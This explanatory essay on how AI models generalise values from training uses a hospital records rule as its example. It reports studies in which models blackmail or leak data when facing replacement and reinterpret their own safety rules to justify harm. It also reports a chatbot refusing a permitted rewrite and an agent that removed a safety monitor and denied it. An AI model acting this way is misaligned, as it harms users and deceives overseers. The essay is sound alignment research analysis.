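In one case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, so that friends would find it more relatable. The chatbot refused and suggested sharing the story as it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, relying on a section called "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", which lets a model push back when a request seems to be against the user's own interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the refusal broke the rules, because another section of the same document allows users to have their own material transformed even when it is sensitive.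 Gemini gave priority to the dignity of the story, while Claude gave priority to the user's freedom to retell it.

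## When training examples fit several values, which one does a model learn?

A developer can also train a model on examples of the desired behaviour, rather than only giving it a document to consult, as in the experiments with judges. Suppose the hospital trains its AI system on thousands of ordinary requests for records, with decisions that the patients, lawyers and doctors all approve of. The system could learn to make these decisions by caring about privacy, clear authorisation or open speech, or just by looking for a signature. These possibilities will lead to different decisions only in a split case, such as the emergency doctor's request.

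More examples of the same kind would not help, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose we want to work out from a set of decisions whether the person who made them cared about privacy or about clear authorisation:

odds after the examples = odds before × P(examples | privacy) / P(examples | authorisation)

If every decision is equally likely under both values, the fraction is 1, and after 10,000 examples the odds are what they were before the first. The odds change quickly when the values favour different decisions. For example, when a patient has signed a form without understanding it, privacy favours withholding the record and clear authorisation favours releasing it. If people act on their value 95% of the time, one decision to withhold multiplies the odds in favour of privacy by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and two multiply them by 361. Language models do not apply this formula, but it suggests that what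 a model learned beforehand should matter a great deal when the examples fit every value, and much less once a few examples favour one value over the others.

A model may also learn a surface feature, such as writing style, instead of a value. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed models up to 40 choices by a user who always preferred, for example, an AI assistant that avoided harm and used formal language to one that was fair and used informal language. They then swapped the styles, so the models had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. Nine models predicted the value only 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the models to go by the value raised this to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

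These were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and they saw the examples in a prompt instead of training on them. Predicting the style is also not always a mistake, since some people care about formal language. Still, the hospital's examples probably share many accidental features, and approving each example does not prevent the system from learning one of them.

### Two explanations for the same taste in cheese

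Developers usually train a language model first to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining) and then on examples of how to behave (fine-tuning). In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two, in which the model reads artificially generated documents that discuss its model specification and the reasons for it. They hoped the model would then draw the intended lesson from the fine-tuning examples.

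Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used examples of a taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have this taste because they favour affordable, easy-to-find things, or because they favour things associated with American culture. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had only been pretrained, and trained one on documents about each specification. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples.

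The two models applied different values to subjects unrelated to cheese. The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on documents about America endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave other models the same documents and general instruction-following training, but no cheese examples. These models showed the values less strongly, which suggests that the documents and the examples worked together. The results are averages over four training runs with different random seeds.

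This resembles the hospital's problem, because the same examples supported two values and the explanation influenced which one the model generalized. But Li and colleagues tested each value with separate questions and did not ask the models to choose between an expensive American car and a cheap import, where the two values conflict.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese examples, or simply made them more pro-America or more thrifty whatever came next. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, they calculated

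T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model endorses 40% of pro-America positions with neither kind of training, 42% after only the cheese examples and 55% after only the documents. If the two effects added up, a model with both kinds of training would endorse 57%. If it endorses 65%, the formula gives 65 − 42 − 55 + 40, or 8 percentage points, which is the extra effect of combining them.

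Six models and two values gave twelve comparisons. The combined effect was clearly positive in six, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. For the Llama model, it was 0.16 for pro-America values and −0.04 for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They ran each condition only once, though, and had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring.

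The distinction matters for understanding how models learn, but it matters less to the hospital's stakeholders. If documents about clear authorisation make the system favour clear authorisation, the lawyers benefit whether or not the training examples contributed.

### Rules with reasons and rules without

Li and colleagues also used a more serious test, which other researchers had developed to study "agentic misalignment". A model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. For this experiment, the specification included, among other things, an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without any tools, so the model had to apply what it learned to a very different situation. The table gives the share of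 tests in which two models acted harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the published models themselves and got similar results, except that the last figure for Qwen3 was about 11%, not far below the 14% achieved with examples alone. Reading the documents also helped less when there were many more examples. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero with or without the documents.

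A developer who wants a specification to work well in new situations could explain its rules or add more detailed ones. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, and the second added the values and motives behind each one. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The Qwen models had the same amount of training on each specification.

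Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour and what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. The table shows how often this happened.

| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons worked better than subrules for both models, although for Qwen3 there was little misuse left to prevent. One plausible explanation is that stating a rule's purpose makes a model less likely to rationalize that the rule does not apply.

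In these specifications, however, one group wrote all the reasons, and the reasons supported keeping the rules. The hospital's parties could not agree on what counts as misuse. If the system released an unconscious patient's record for the sake of open speech, the lawyers, but not the doctors, would call that misuse. A specification that gave only the lawyers' reason would probably reduce such releases, and a researcher who shared the lawyers' view would record that as an improvement.

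The benefit of giving reasons may also depend on the model's later training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models on three constitutions that also shared five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, another said that they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third used one rule, to favour America, to justify the other four. When asked to explain their choices, the models that had learned a reason cited it. But after further training that rewarded breaking some of the rules, the reason made little difference to how the models behaved. Li and colleagues did not train their models against the specification in this way, so the two results are compatible.

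### Teaching Claude and Gemini why

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which a model declined an opportunity to misbehave. The examples closely resembled the tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, but the training reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also discussed its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%.

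Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence that reasons matter more than correct actions, but the comparison does not separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of which reasons were given. To produce the best set of examples, they instructed the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, but it may have changed what the answers recommended as well as how fully they explained it.

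In another set of examples, which looked quite unlike the tests, a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples brought the rate down to around 1%, matching the effect of about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The most important step in preparing the advice was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so the advice helped mainly when it carried the constitution's reasoning.

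Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In experiments on smaller models, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens those that score well. But that training targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded the same sort of behaviour the documents described. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

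Google DeepMind's interpretability team extended the work of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short list of good traits, generated documents about a world in which Gemini has them, and then fine-tuned the model on conversations that displayed them. The conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably act on them.

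When the team trained the model on conversations in which asking for clarification was sensible, the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification everywhere. The same could happen with a rule that serves several purposes. A hospital that trained its system only on cases where protecting privacy was right might get a system that withholds patient information from an emergency doctor.

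The other lesson is that the most successful document explained how to trade the traits off against one another and when not to follow them, though the team did not test whether that was why it succeeded. If it was, the hospital would need to write down how much privacy to give up for open speech, which its parties never settled.

### Why the explanation sometimes stops mattering

Two months before Li and colleagues published their results, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much weaker ones. The researchers trained one version of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs face a choice and behave well. They trained a second version on a similar number of documents in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding.

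On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the version trained on text about good behaviour did best and the one trained on text about bad behaviour did worst. The difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. These two versions scored about the same on all but two of the conversation tests, and the one trained on text about bad behaviour did better on one of those two. When the models worked as agents, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

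These findings do not contradict the cheese experiment, because the studies differed in what the models read and in what they did afterwards.

| Study | What the model read | Training afterwards | Effect of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of its specification | Examples that follow the specification | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussions of its constitution, and stories | General examples, then rewards for harmlessness | Large, and it lasted |
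| Google DeepMind | Descriptions of Gemini's good traits | Conversations that display the traits | Positive on most tests |
| OpenAI | Scenarios about AIs in general | Reasoning, with no safety training | Mostly gone on realistic tests |

The OpenAI documents did include reasons why the AI had rejected the alternative. But they described other AIs' choices in particular scenarios, not the model's own rules or the reasons for them. No later examples connected the documents to the model's own behaviour. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and lists knowledge of a model's specification as something still to test. It is hard to tell which difference matters most, because no study changed them one at a time.

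Baines and colleagues came closer to doing so in an invented world where an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. The AI can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter based on skill and how recently each crew has worked, but never on cost. Some models read documents about AIs that maximise profit, and others read about AIs that follow the charter. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. Finally, the researchers tested the models on voyages where the cheapest crew was not the right choice under the charter.

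The documents almost completely determined which motive the model learned, but only while every example fitted both motives. The researchers also replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the motive the model had not read about.

| Examples | Read about the charter, and follows it | Read about profit, and maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the other motive | 13% | 46% |

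The Bayesian calculation makes this less surprising. The other 98% of the examples were no evidence either way, so the only evidence about which motive to follow came from 164 cases. More worryingly, after the 2% had reversed their behaviour, the models that had read about the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as before. Hospital staff who asked the system what the consent rule was for might be told it was for privacy, even though the system no longer acted on that motive.

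In a variation, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. This mixture removed most of the influence of the documents the models had read, although equal evidence on each side might have been expected to leave that influence intact. The formula compares only two possibilities, but a model can also learn that each motive sometimes prevails. Real records of a hospital's decisions would probably be mixed in the same way, since some clerks would have sided with the doctors in an emergency and others with the lawyers.

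The training method also mattered. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first. When it did reason, it often considered the charter's requirements, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues used a few model families and mostly one training run per condition, and they expect that leading developers have better methods. Their results are still a good reason not to treat a published explanation as proof of what a model has learned.

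### Whoever writes the explanation

These experiments suggest that whoever writes an explanation can decide which party's reason a model extends to new cases, provided that the examples fit every party's reason and later training does not favour another. Suppose the hospital asks its lawyers to write the training documents. They accurately describe the consent rule as a way to keep clear evidence of who authorised what, which is why they agreed to it. The patients and doctors check the examples and find nothing to object to, but in the first emergency the system applies the lawyers' reason and withholds the record.

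The patients and doctors could have discovered this earlier only by reading the documents or by testing the system on a case that divided the parties. Training documents can be manipulated in the same way textualists fear committee reports can be, and they may affect later decisions more directly, because a judge can ignore a committee report.

Leaving out the reasons would not make the system neutral. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. For the hospital, that would mean whatever the model had learned about medical records from a huge collection of text. The people who choose the examples also influence what the model learns. If the doctors contributed a couple of hundred emergency cases to a set of 10,000, those cases might outweigh everything the lawyers had written.

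Even an author who means to promote a single value cannot easily predict how this will affect the others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values. They scored each effect as a share of the possible change. For example, if a model sided with privacy in 40% of conflicts before training on honesty and in 55% afterwards, it gained 15 of a possible 60 points, a score of 0.25. If it fell to 30%, it lost 10 of a possible 40 points, a score of −0.25.

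Liu and colleagues tried to predict these scores before training. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the models' internal activity when they applied each value worked better (0.45). The hospital's parties could therefore agree on a carefully worded statement about privacy and still not know how training on it would affect open speech.

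None of these studies trained a model on several rival reasons for the same rule. In the cheese and voyage experiments, each model's training text described only one motive. The specifications that included reasons gave explanations meant to work together. The mixed examples in the voyage experiment come closest, but they showed rival choices without stating that different people supported the same rule for different reasons.

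Researchers could easily extend the cheese experiment. They could write a specification stating that some people want the model to prefer cream cheese because it is affordable and others because it is American, train the model on the same examples, and ask it to choose between the expensive American car and the cheap import. They could also vary which reason came first, how many documents mentioned each reason, and how many people held it. The model might follow the reason it had read about most often, look for a compromise, or point out that the two groups would disagree. Someone who writes three parties' reasons into a specification cannot currently know which of these to expect.

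## What should an AI do when the parties' reasons diverge?

Even if a developer could control which reason a model learned, the hospital would still have to choose one. The hard case is an unconscious patient whose record an emergency doctor needs immediately. Withholding the record serves the patients' purpose slightly and the lawyers' purpose more, but the harm to the doctors' purpose is much greater.

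The AI system could follow the rule's wording and report the problem. It could depart from the wording only where every party's reason supports doing so. It could weigh the parties' values. Or it could return the question to the parties or to whoever has the authority to amend the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models for elements of all four.

### Four answers to the emergency doctor

A system that keeps to the rule's wording can still tell the doctor at once that it cannot send the record without a signed form, name the people who can overrule it, and report the case to whoever maintains the rule. It stays within the authority the parties gave it, and the doctor knows immediately to look elsewhere. But this patient may receive a drug they are allergic to while the doctor looks for someone with authority. The report can only help later patients, and only if somebody acts on it, which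 the lawyers have no reason to do quickly because the wording suits them.

If a system departs from the rule's wording only when every party supports the departure, each party has a sufficient reason of its own to accept it, as the convergence view requires. Such a system would accept consent on video but refuse the emergency doctor, because even the patients' slight interest in privacy would block the release.

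That is an odd thing to do on the patients' behalf, since they are the people most likely to be unconscious one day. They supported the consent rule to protect their privacy, but they also want to survive, and nobody recorded that wish because it was not a reason for the rule. The lawyers presumably don't want patients to die for lack of a form either. People who explain why they support a rule seldom list the things they would never give up for it. A system that considers only the stated purposes will miss these things, and may find a conflict where the parties would see none. If it considers everything the parties care about, it may find that they agree about the emergency, but it will have to guess at wishes nobody stated.

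Weighing the values against each other removes the veto. Every purpose counts, and a party with more at stake counts for more. Most people would decide this way if all three interests were their own. The scores favour release only under some weightings of the values, and the parties never agreed on one.

But the system may have more than two options. Suppose it could send a summary of the patient's allergies, medicines and main conditions once the doctor has signed a statement that the patient is in danger. The scores below, again invented, compare each action with releasing the whole record.

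| Action | Privacy | Clear authorisation | Open speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the record | +1 | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Send a summary | +0.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Release the whole record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we multiply the doctors' scores by k, the totals are 4 − 5k for withholding, 3 − 0.5k for the summary and 0 for full release. The summary scores highest whenever k is between about 0.22 and 6. With only the other two options, the best choice changed at k = 0.8, so the hospital needed to know the exchange rate quite accurately. With the summary available, it could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and still make the same choice. A system that looks for a better option before weighing the scores therefore depends much less on whoever sets the scale. The summary still fails the unanimity test, because privacy and clear authorisation each score half a point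 higher if the system sends nothing.

The last answer is for the system to ask. The parties left the question open, so on this view a system that settles it for them exceeds its role, even if it chooses wisely. A meeting of patients, lawyers and doctors would have the most authority but might take weeks to arrange. A committee with the power to amend the rule might need days. A duty officer could answer in minutes, if the groups had already agreed to have one. The system has to do something in the meantime, so asking must always be combined with one of the other answers. If the system sends nothing while it waits, it treats the emergency doctor the same way as a system that follows the rule's wording.

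### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes two ways to guide a model: clear rules and good judgment. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify and are harder for a manipulative user to get round. But they can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their goal. Good judgment adapts better but is harder to predict or check. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when the model's judgment may not be robust, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Otherwise they generally prefer judgment. They keep a few fixed limits, called hard constraints, and try to explain these too, because they want Claude to understand the reasons and ideally agree with them.

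They also worry about what a model learns from a rigid rule. If it learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that isn't in the person's interest, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The hospital should worry similarly about a system that learns to refuse emergency doctors.

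Claude weighs people's reasons according to their roles. It should give weight to instructions from its "principals": Anthropic, operators (businesses and developers who build products with Claude) and users. Other people's interests matter, but Claude does not act on their behalf. Here the hospital is the operator, the emergency doctor is a user, and the patient is a third party. When an operator's goals conflict with a user's, Claude should lean towards the operator unless, for example, doing so would significantly harm third parties or keep users from help they urgently need. A refusal that endangers the patient could well fall under one of these exceptions, so the constitution gives the system grounds to depart from the consent rule. The constitution also warns against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, and releasing a record to the wrong person could be one.

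These roles do not distinguish between the hospital's three groups, who all speak through a single instruction from the operator. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to interpret an unclear instruction by asking what the operator would most plausibly want. In one of their examples, an operator tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have wanted formality and forgotten about other languages, or may have wanted English specifically. If nothing else settles it, Claude might answer formally in both languages. This is an example of the second answer, since the reply suits either purpose. But the difficulty there is that Claude doesn't know the operator's one purpose, whereas the hospital could tell Claude all three of its purposes without making the emergency any easier.

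In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, and four other values: harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need to handle situations their instructions don't address while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

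Being faithful to people's intent does not allow a model to act on whatever it thinks they really want, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows only the literal instructions fails in cases its users did not anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model may raise considerations that could change a person's mind, but should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions and to its own document.

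At the hospital, this favours asking the lawyers over releasing the record on a prediction that they would come to agree. Yet the system has to act on some view of what the rule requires before they reply, and the intentions behind the rule conflict. The chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions by source, settles conflicts between a developer and a user, but it cannot rank three groups who wrote one developer instruction together. OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025) told the model to consider the plausible goals of "stakeholders (including developers, users, third parties, and OpenAI)" when interpreting instructions. That list is broad enough to include everyone at the hospital, but it doesn't specify how much weight each stakeholder's goals should get.

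The two companies differ more over what to do when principles conflict. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to default to inaction if two of its highest-level principles conflicted. Askell and colleagues say that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. The consent rule would not be among OpenAI's highest-level principles, so the instruction would not have covered it. But a hospital that adopted the same default would side with the lawyers in every emergency, since inaction means withholding the record. Inaction is a sensible default when it leaves everyone roughly as they were, which is not the case for an unconscious patient.

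Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for rules with several purposes, because an example whose answer every purpose supports can't show a model which purpose should prevail when they conflict.

### Whether an imagined agreement can replace a real one

If there is no time to ask the parties, the system could try to work out what they would agree to. Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed something like this.

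In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the one true moral theory. Studying people's behaviour will not settle which principles are fair, because someone has to choose whose behaviour to study and people can be mistaken. Gabriel considers three sources of fair principles: ideas that already have wide support, such as human rights; the choices people would make without knowing their own position in society; and democratic methods of combining views.

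The second of these, which Rawls called choosing behind a veil of ignorance, gives a fairly clear answer in the emergency. Someone who did not know whether they would be a patient, a lawyer or a doctor would probably let emergency doctors see what they need, because anyone can end up unconscious. The actual lawyers know they are lawyers, and may object that they never agreed to choose this way. But they would find it awkward to defend a rule they would reject if they might be the patient.

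The hospital could also look for a fair general principle for handling split cases, such as "in an emergency, do what a duty officer decides". The groups might accept that principle for different reasons too, and some unusual case would eventually divide them. But each such agreement leaves fewer cases unsettled than the one before, and the parties can reach it before anyone knows who will benefit.

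Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating people's preferences as the target of alignment at all. They think an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, which the affected stakeholders should negotiate and agree on. This view is contractualist, meaning that it justifies standards by what people could agree to. On this view, the hospital's system should act as a good keeper of medical records would. People already expect such a person not to sell records to employers or let a patient die over paperwork, and these expectations set some limits that the parties never listed among their reasons. However, the lawyers and doctors may expect different things of a records keeper, in which case they have to negotiate what the role requires as well as the rule.

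Because real negotiation is slow, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems approximate its results. An agent would have several methods that balance accuracy against effort. It could apply a familiar rule in an ordinary case and, in an unusual one, spend more effort imagining what the parties would agree to. This makes the four answers seem more compatible. The hospital's system could follow the rule's wording when an employer asks for a record without consent, because any agreement the parties might reach would give the same result. For the unconscious patient, it would simulate a bargain and might arrive at something like the summary with the doctor's signed statement.

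A simulated bargain is weak because the lawyers did not take part in it. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes applies here, since predicting that they would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. The prediction may also be poor. In the restaurant experiments, models' answers varied less than people's, so a model that plays all three parties may find agreement too easily. Still, people often have to guess what an absent colleague or relative would accept, and we don't usually blame them if they had no time to ask, guessed carefully and told the person afterwards. The proposal is most convincing as a way to choose a temporary action that the real parties can overturn.

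How the system represents the parties' values also affects how well it can simulate them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises preference rankings, utility functions and unstructured text as ways of representing what people value. It calls for "thick" models, which have more structure and can distinguish a lasting value from a passing preference. The added detail can show whether the parties' values really conflict. Suppose the hospital recorded that patients wanted to prevent others from using their records against them, instead of recording only "privacy, +1". An emergency doctor who reads a record to treat the patient isn't using it against them, so one of the two objections to release disappears. If the patients wanted to decide for themselves who knows about their illnesses, the objection stands. *Full-Stack Alignment* also calls for institutions, not only AI systems, to fit what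 people value. Even a very good model of why patients value privacy would not help them if the committee never read the system's reports.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise a deeper objection in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They argue that crowdsourced moral judgments, training on human feedback, and constitutions for AI all fail to give people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept an AI's morally controversial decisions. Such a reason could be epistemic (the AI is likely to be right) or political (it has the standing to decide). A hospital lawyer who opposes the release could reject both, because nobody has shown that the system is a moral expert, and the groups gave it a rule about signatures, not the authority to balance their interests.

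This objection is strongest against weighing the parties' reasons, and weaker where the parties have authorised a method. If the three groups agree that the system may send a summary in an emergency and that a duty officer will review each case, a lawyer who dislikes one decision still has a political reason to accept it. A hospital can arrange this much more easily than a company whose model serves people all over the world. The objection also applies to refusals. An emergency doctor can reasonably ask who gave the system the authority to let a patient suffer for the sake of a form, and the rule's wording justifies the refusal only if the parties meant it to cover such cases. Schuster and Kilov therefore give the hospital a strong reason to return the question to the parties, but their argument doesn't settle what the system should do in the minutes before the parties reply.

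### What a thousand people agreed on

Developers who want their rules to have authority can ask the public to help write them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from a growing view that developers should not be the only people who decide how language models behave. It reports the best-known attempt to have the public write a model's constitution. Anthropic's post of the same name describes the procedure in detail.

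Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing statements or add their own on Polis, an online platform for large discussions. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept the statements that reached a threshold of agreement within both, so a larger group could not outvote a smaller one.

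The organisers then trained a small model on the resulting constitution and compared it with a model trained on one that Anthropic's staff had written. People found the two models about equally helpful and harmless, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social dimensions. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts and values.

The participants did not vote on the final wording, so an official could not appeal to the vote to defend the exact words of a principle. After moderation left 275 statements, the organisers removed duplicates and merged similar ideas, for example combining separate statements about racist remarks, encouraging racism and discrimination into one principle. They also rewrote statements such as "The AI should not do X" as instructions to choose one response over another, which the training method required. Anthropic openly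 acknowledges that this took many subjective decisions.

The organisers also left out statements on which the two groups disagreed. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving them out was fair, since neither had support from both groups. But this kept the rules that people with different priorities could agree on and discarded the clearest evidence of how their priorities differed. A model trained on the result has no guidance from the public about cases where liberty and the common good conflict.

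Anthropic describes how the organisers recruited participants, wrote sample statements, and moderated and merged contributions, but mentions no step at which participants explained their votes. Some may have included a reason in a statement they wrote. The votes are indirect evidence of participants' values, since people who vote alike on many statements may have similar values, but do not show why a particular person supported a particular rule.

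For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each review 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, rank four possible responses to each request, and explain their choices. A model that applied the Model Spec to the same responses agreed with people's rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers used the explanations to propose changes to the Spec. In one case, a researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which an automated method missed.

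So recording reasons is practical on this scale, but participants gave reasons for preferring one response to another, not for supporting a rule. OpenAI acknowledges that inferring support for a rule from those reasons is "not an exact science", and that the only way to be sure would be to go back and ask people about the proposed change, which the researchers did not do. Participants also judged each issue in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and the researchers concentrated on preferences that people shared. We can therefore learn little from the study about what people would want when their reasons diverge.

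If the organisers of a public vote recorded why people supported each rule, they could find cases where those reasons are likely to diverge before a model has to handle them. The record would also date from before any dispute, when people had less motive to slant their reasons. A system that departs from a rule's wording only when every party's reason supports doing so cannot work without such a record.

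But asking for reasons could also destroy agreements, as the search for a shared theory did at Sunstein's law school. Two groups of voters might stop supporting a rule once each learns why the other likes it. Within OpenAI, by contrast, guidance for people who draft the Model Spec says the document should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them", and the company reports that consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. The settings may explain the difference, since OpenAI's staff share an employer and need to finish a document, while members of the public can leave. Whoever summarises the reasons would also gain influence over how a model reads the rule. And people whose reasons are religious or unpopular may not want them on record.

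Collecting a written reason for every vote would also have been a lot of work, since it would have meant 38,252 explanations, or about 34 from each participant. The organisers could instead have taken only the rules that both groups accepted and asked about one or two difficult cases for each. "Should the system send the record if the patient is unconscious?" is easier to answer than "Why do you support written consent?", and a model can use the answer directly. People can also answer it without revealing their religion or philosophy. But somebody has to think of the difficult cases first, so reasons would still be useful for the cases nobody foresaw.

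### Stakes, time, trust and repetition

Whether high stakes favour a firm rule depends on the case. Askell and colleagues count the risk of serious mistakes as a reason for firm rules. This fits a rule against giving records to employers, because a wrong release does great harm and a refusal does little. In the emergency, a mistake in either direction could be serious, so high stakes are mainly a reason for the hospital to settle the question in advance and to look for an option, such as the summary, that limits the worst outcome for everyone.

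Reversibility usually favours withholding a record, because nobody can undo a release. OpenAI similarly told its models in 2025 to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and to ask before taking costly ones when the user's intention is unclear. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version keeps the principle about side effects but lets users override it. The unconscious patient is an exception, because nobody can undo the wrong treatment either. A choice is reversible only if the alternative will still be open when the answer arrives, so withholding stops being reversible once the doctor has to act.

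Whether the system should wait for an answer depends on how likely the answer is to change what it does. Let q be that probability, L the loss it would avoid by changing, c the cost of each minute's delay and t the number of minutes. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × L > c × t

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the duty officer would choose differently, a wrong choice loses 10 points, and each minute of delay loses 0.2. Asking then avoids an expected loss of 4 points, so the system should wait up to 20 minutes for an answer. This calculation works only if somebody can say what counts as a loss, and the parties dispute that. Still, it shows why the system should ask more readily when it is unsure and the request is not urgent, as when an insurer wants a record by next month. The system can also act while it asks, by sending the summary immediately and leaving the rest of the record to the duty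 officer.

Impostors can also exploit an exception for emergencies. In the invented scores, releasing the whole record to a genuine emergency doctor is 1 point better than withholding it. Suppose that releasing it to an impostor is as bad as releasing it to the employer, which was 10 points worse than withholding it. If a fraction f of such requests are fraudulent, release is better only if (1 − f) × 1 is greater than f × 10, so f must be below 1/11, or about 9%. Sending the summary is 3.5 points better than withholding it in a genuine case. Even if the summary did as much harm as the whole record in an impostor's hands, sending it would still be better than withholding it if fewer than about 26% of requests were fraudulent. A quick check of the doctor's identity might therefore help more than a better theory of whose reasons count.

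How much the system should decide for itself depends on how much the hospital can trust it, as Shapiro argued about officials. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Constantin reports that a week before publishing the new version, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Any answer that relies on a model's reports, including the first, is unsuitable if that model conceals what it has done.

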